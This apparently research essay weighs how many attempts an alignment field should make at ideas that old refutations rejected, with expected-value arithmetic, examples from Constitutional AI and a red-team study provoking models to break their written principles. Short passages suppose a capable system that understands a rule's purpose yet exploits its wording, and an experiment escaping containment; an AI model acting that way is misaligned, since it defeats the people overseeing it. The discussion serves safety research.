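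The middle row shows where people would end up if they cared only about winning a prize. Some would move to the less crowded method to improve their odds. Kitcher concludes that ambition can spread a field's effort better than a pure wish to be right. *Research Motivations and the Division of Cognitive Labor* replies that curiosity could do the same, since a neglected area offers more to discover.

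Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous demonstrations that moving continents would require impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks the field was better off for this, even if du Toit was unreasonable to believe the theory.

The model assumes that people can recognise a correct answer, which is often untrue in alignment. If reviewers cannot tell a method that works on very capable systems from one that only appears to, more attempts will also produce more false successes.

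### How many attempts are worth making?

A simpler calculation gives a rough idea of how much repetition an old refutation should allow. All the numbers are invented. Let

- p be the chance that the refutation is sound and still applies
- s be the chance that one attempt succeeds if it is not
- V be the value of success
- c be the cost of an attempt, including whatever else the person could have done with the time.

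Suppose a funder plans several attempts, which succeed or fail independently if the refutation is wrong. An attempt that comes after k others adds something only if the refutation is wrong, the other k fail and this one succeeds. It is therefore worth paying for while

(1 − p) × s × (1 − s)^k × V > c.

With p = 0.9, s = 0.05, V = 1,000 and c = 1, the first attempt is worth 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5, or five times c. Each later attempt is worth 5% less than the one before, and the 32nd is the last worth more than c. Together, the 32 attempts have about an 8% chance of success. More attempts can't raise this above 10%, because they all fail if the refutation is right.

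| Chance that the refutation is sound and still applies | Attempts worth making |
|---|---|
| 50% | 63 |
| 90% | 32 |
| 95% | 18 |
| 97% | 8 |
| 98% | 0 |
| 99.99% | 0 |

The answer is similar for a funder who waits for each result before deciding on the next attempt. Each failure would raise the funder's confidence in the refutation, from 90% at the start to just under 98% after 33 failures in a row. A 34th attempt would still be worth making, but if it failed too, the funder should stop.

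People who think alignment will decide whether humanity survives may object that V should be far more than 1,000. If V were a million, 32 attempts would be worth making even against a refutation that is 99.99% likely to be right. But c would rise too, because other alignment projects would also be worth more, and anyone who repeats an old idea gives up the chance to work on one of them.

The answer depends most on p, which people can easily set too high. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that an argument can establish how likely something is only on the assumption that the argument is sound. They estimate from retraction rates in biomedical journals that at least one paper in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and probably more, since many flawed papers are never retracted. A single argument can therefore seldom justify 99.99% confidence, though several independent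 arguments can, as they do against perpetual motion.

Ord and colleagues also distinguish errors in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. In old refutations, the model of the machine is often the weakest part. Minsky and Papert's calculations were correct, but their single-layer model did not fit later networks. If a newcomer is 99% sure of a refutation's logic but only 90% sure that it describes today's systems, p is about 89%, and checking the logic again would hardly change it.

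However, a flaw in a refutation does not make the proposal good. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* explains that finding a flaw in an argument moves you back towards what you believed before you heard it. Most new ideas fail without anyone refuting them, so s should usually be small.

### Thirty-two copies of one attempt

The 32 attempts are worth making only if enough of them differ. If all 32 newcomers try the same thing, they succeed or fail together, so their chance of success is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, the same as for one person. The field then spends 32 on something worth 5. If they make four different attempts, the chance rises to about 1.9%, which is worth 18.5, still less than the 32 spent.

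This supports Wentworth's complaint better than any argument that the newcomers' ideas are bad. A second attempt at the same idea has some value, because the first may have failed through a programming error or a lack of skill, but a thirtieth has little.

Newcomers can avoid much of this waste by reading. Suppose an attempt takes a year, and reading the refutation and the replies to it takes three days, or about 1% as long. The reading is worth doing if it has more than about a 1% chance of showing that the attempt is hopeless or a repeat. The weakest obligation, to know of a refutation, therefore applies to almost anyone about to spend months on an idea.

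The next obligation, to answer the refutation, becomes reasonable when a newcomer asks other people for funding. In the comments under Wentworth's post, Davidmanheim wrote that almost anyone promising and willing to learn could already get money for at least a few months of study, but that somebody interested only in one of the ideas on Wentworth's list would need "a really great argument". Wentworth wanted funders to go further and pay newcomers specifically to mature as researchers. Under such a scheme, a failed first attempt is partly a training cost, which makes it easier to justify one repeat, but not 30 repeats.

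### Four questions to ask

To set p for a particular refutation, and to check that an attempt is not a copy, a newcomer can ask:

1. **What did the refutation assume about the system?** Byrnes's paint shaker, for example, assumes an agent that learns mainly from reward.
2. **Does the assumption still hold?** The newcomer should ask this about the system they have in mind, which may be today's chatbot or something far more capable.
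3. **Did the refutation deny that the proposal would be useful, or only that it would be sufficient?** The objection that people cannot judge the work of very capable systems, for instance, denies only that RLHF is sufficient.
4. **What does the new attempt do differently?** A good answer names the step at which the old proposal failed and says what replaces it, as Cohen and colleagues did when they repaired AIXI. "We'll be more careful" is not an answer.

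In answering the last question, a newcomer can also choose an attempt that will be informative even if it fails. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists expected to teach them a great deal whether or not it found the Higgs boson. An alignment experiment that can show where an old objection stops applying has some of the same advantage.

Recent progress on an idea, or the lack of it, is a poor guide to whether an old refutation should bind a newcomer. Duerr and Fischer note that research on general relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then revived. Progress may be slow only because few people are working on an idea, and a famous refutation is one reason people stop working on it.

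### An example: governing an AI by written principles

The idea of giving machines written rules is older than the field. Hibbard objected that rules have loopholes, and Yudkowsky objected that no short list covers every case.

Both objections assume a powerful machine that applies the words of a rule without sharing its purpose. That assumption fits current language models badly, because they usually interpret an instruction much as a person would. It may fit a future system that learns mainly from outcomes, because such a system could understand the purpose and still exploit the wording.

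The objections also concern whether rules are enough to make a very powerful machine safe. Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky showed that written principles could not improve a weaker assistant. The same refutation can therefore have a high p against relying on rules to control a superintelligence and a low p against using rules at all.

Developers have also changed the method. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, they train the model using written principles instead of programming rules into it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the process, which starts with a model trained to be as helpful as possible, even when that does harm. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and revises it. Further training on the results makes the model much less harmful but somewhat less helpful.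 In small models, the artificial data can badly damage performance.

The documents have also grown. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) runs to about 30,000 words. In it, Anthropic distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating its judgement, and says it wants Claude to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to behave well in all circumstances. This directly addresses the problem that no list covers every case, but it relies on training to instil the judgement.

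*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested how well this works by splitting Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's equivalent into 197, then having an AI agent try to provoke violations in conversation. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the documents may not account for the whole drop. But the fact that models follow most of a long list of principles under pressure is good evidence against the claim that the approach is useless.

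Part of the old objection has turned out to be right. Two sensible principles can conflict, as when a user asks for help with a dangerous diet and the model is supposed to both respect people's choices and protect their health. Researchers at Anthropic built test cases from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in use, which is far more detailed than any document of principles written for a model. They found many cases in which models resolved the same conflict differently, and they argue that unclear principles also send mixed signals in training. Arb Research's review of technical AI safety work in 2025 still lists such documents as an attempt to solve the problem that "value is fragile and hard to specify".

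Someone who now proposes a short list of unbreakable laws as the only safeguard for a superintelligence should drop the idea unless they have something new to say about loopholes. A newcomer who wants to train models on written principles can go ahead, but should explain what the model will do when the principles conflict and how anyone could tell whether it still follows them after long training on outcomes.

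### Trying a method and relying on it

An objection that is too weak to stop research may be strong enough to stop deployment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deploying a method brings a benefit of 10 if it works and a loss of 1,000 if it fails, and that it fails only if a certain objection is right. Deployment is then worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 1,000,

which requires p to be below about 1%. In the earlier calculation, an objection had to be at least 98% likely to be right before it ruled out a first attempt at research. Here, an objection that is only 2% likely to be right is enough to rule out deployment.

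The burden of proof therefore shifts to the developer, who needs a very strong case against the critic, whereas a researcher may carry on until the critic's case is very strong. One reassuring argument will seldom be enough. Ord and colleagues imagine a report with an estimated catastrophe risk of one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens if it is, the true risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure.

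Research and reliance can be hard to tell apart. An experiment can rely on its containment, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Anyone deciding whether an attempt is worth making has to consider this kind of damage. A sensible rule is to treat a test as reliance if people could not contain or undo the results of a failure, whatever the developer calls it.

Researchers can also encourage others to rely on a method they are only exploring themselves, which was Byrnes's main worry about Silver and Sutton. A researcher who publishes a promising result on a refuted idea should therefore state the old objection and say whether the result answers it, even if the experiment was harmless.

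### What critics owe in return

Many refutations do not give newcomers the answers to these four questions. Critics should record what kind of system they have in mind, which step of the proposal fails, whether they are denying that the proposal is useful or only that it is sufficient, and what result would change their minds. If they later see such a result, they should say so where newcomers will find the original objection. These practices would have prevented much of the dispute between Barnett and MIRI.

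The work need not take long. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each area for its 2025 review, which aims to help new researchers find the standing critiques of each approach and also tracks research that did not succeed. Arb Research warns that its reviewers are not specialists in most of the areas, so a critic who knows the subject could do better in the same time. A written record also spares critics from answering the same proposal repeatedly.

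Good records are not enough if people read more into them than the critics wrote, as many readers of *Perceptrons* did. Asking too much of critics is also risky, because a critic with a sound but vague suspicion may decide to say nothing.

The force of an objection should depend on how well the critic has specified it. A vague objection is still worth a newcomer's attention, and a developer may have good reason to investigate it before deploying anything. But a critic who wants people to leave an idea alone should have to say exactly what they are ruling out, so that others can tell when the objection no longer applies and newcomers don't have to take it on trust.

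### If time is short

Some researchers expect AI far more capable than people within a few years and may feel that the field has no time to repeat itself. The calculation partly supports them. When time is short, each year of a researcher's work is worth more, so c rises. Doubling c cuts the number of worthwhile attempts from 32 to 18, and at c = 5 no attempt is worthwhile. Projects that would need a decade to show results are ruled out.

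Kitcher also makes an exception for cases where immediate action is very valuable. In his model of rival theories, a field can either back the likelier theory at once or divide its effort and settle the question later. Suppose one theory is 60% likely to be true and the other 40%, and a true theory has a 70% chance of overcoming its problems if enough people work on it. Dividing the field is then better only if a settled answer later is worth at least 29% as much as backing the right theory from the start. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, dividing is never better. But this model assumes that exactly one theory is true, whereas developers can combine several alignment methods that each help a little. The story about the molecule is a closer match because it is about choosing methods. The chemists in it wanted an answer as quickly as possible and still did better by dividing their effort.

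A deadline also means that researchers can't rely on someone correcting a mistaken refutation later. Most physicists took decades to notice the objection to von Neumann's proof, but they had no deadline. If alignment researchers have only five years, they must try their unlikely ideas at the same time as the likely ones or not at all. It is therefore more important that their attempts differ and that newcomers quickly learn what others have tried.

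Automation may also lower the cost of an attempt, because agents like Chen's can try methods quickly and cheaply. If that cost fell from 1 to 0.01, a refutation would have to be 99.98% likely to be right before it ruled out a first try, and trying an idea could take less time than reading why it fails. This applies only where a test can score the result. Where people have to judge each attempt themselves, a short deadline makes their attention the scarcest resource, and newcomers who cannot say how their attempt differs from earlier ones should not ask for that attention.
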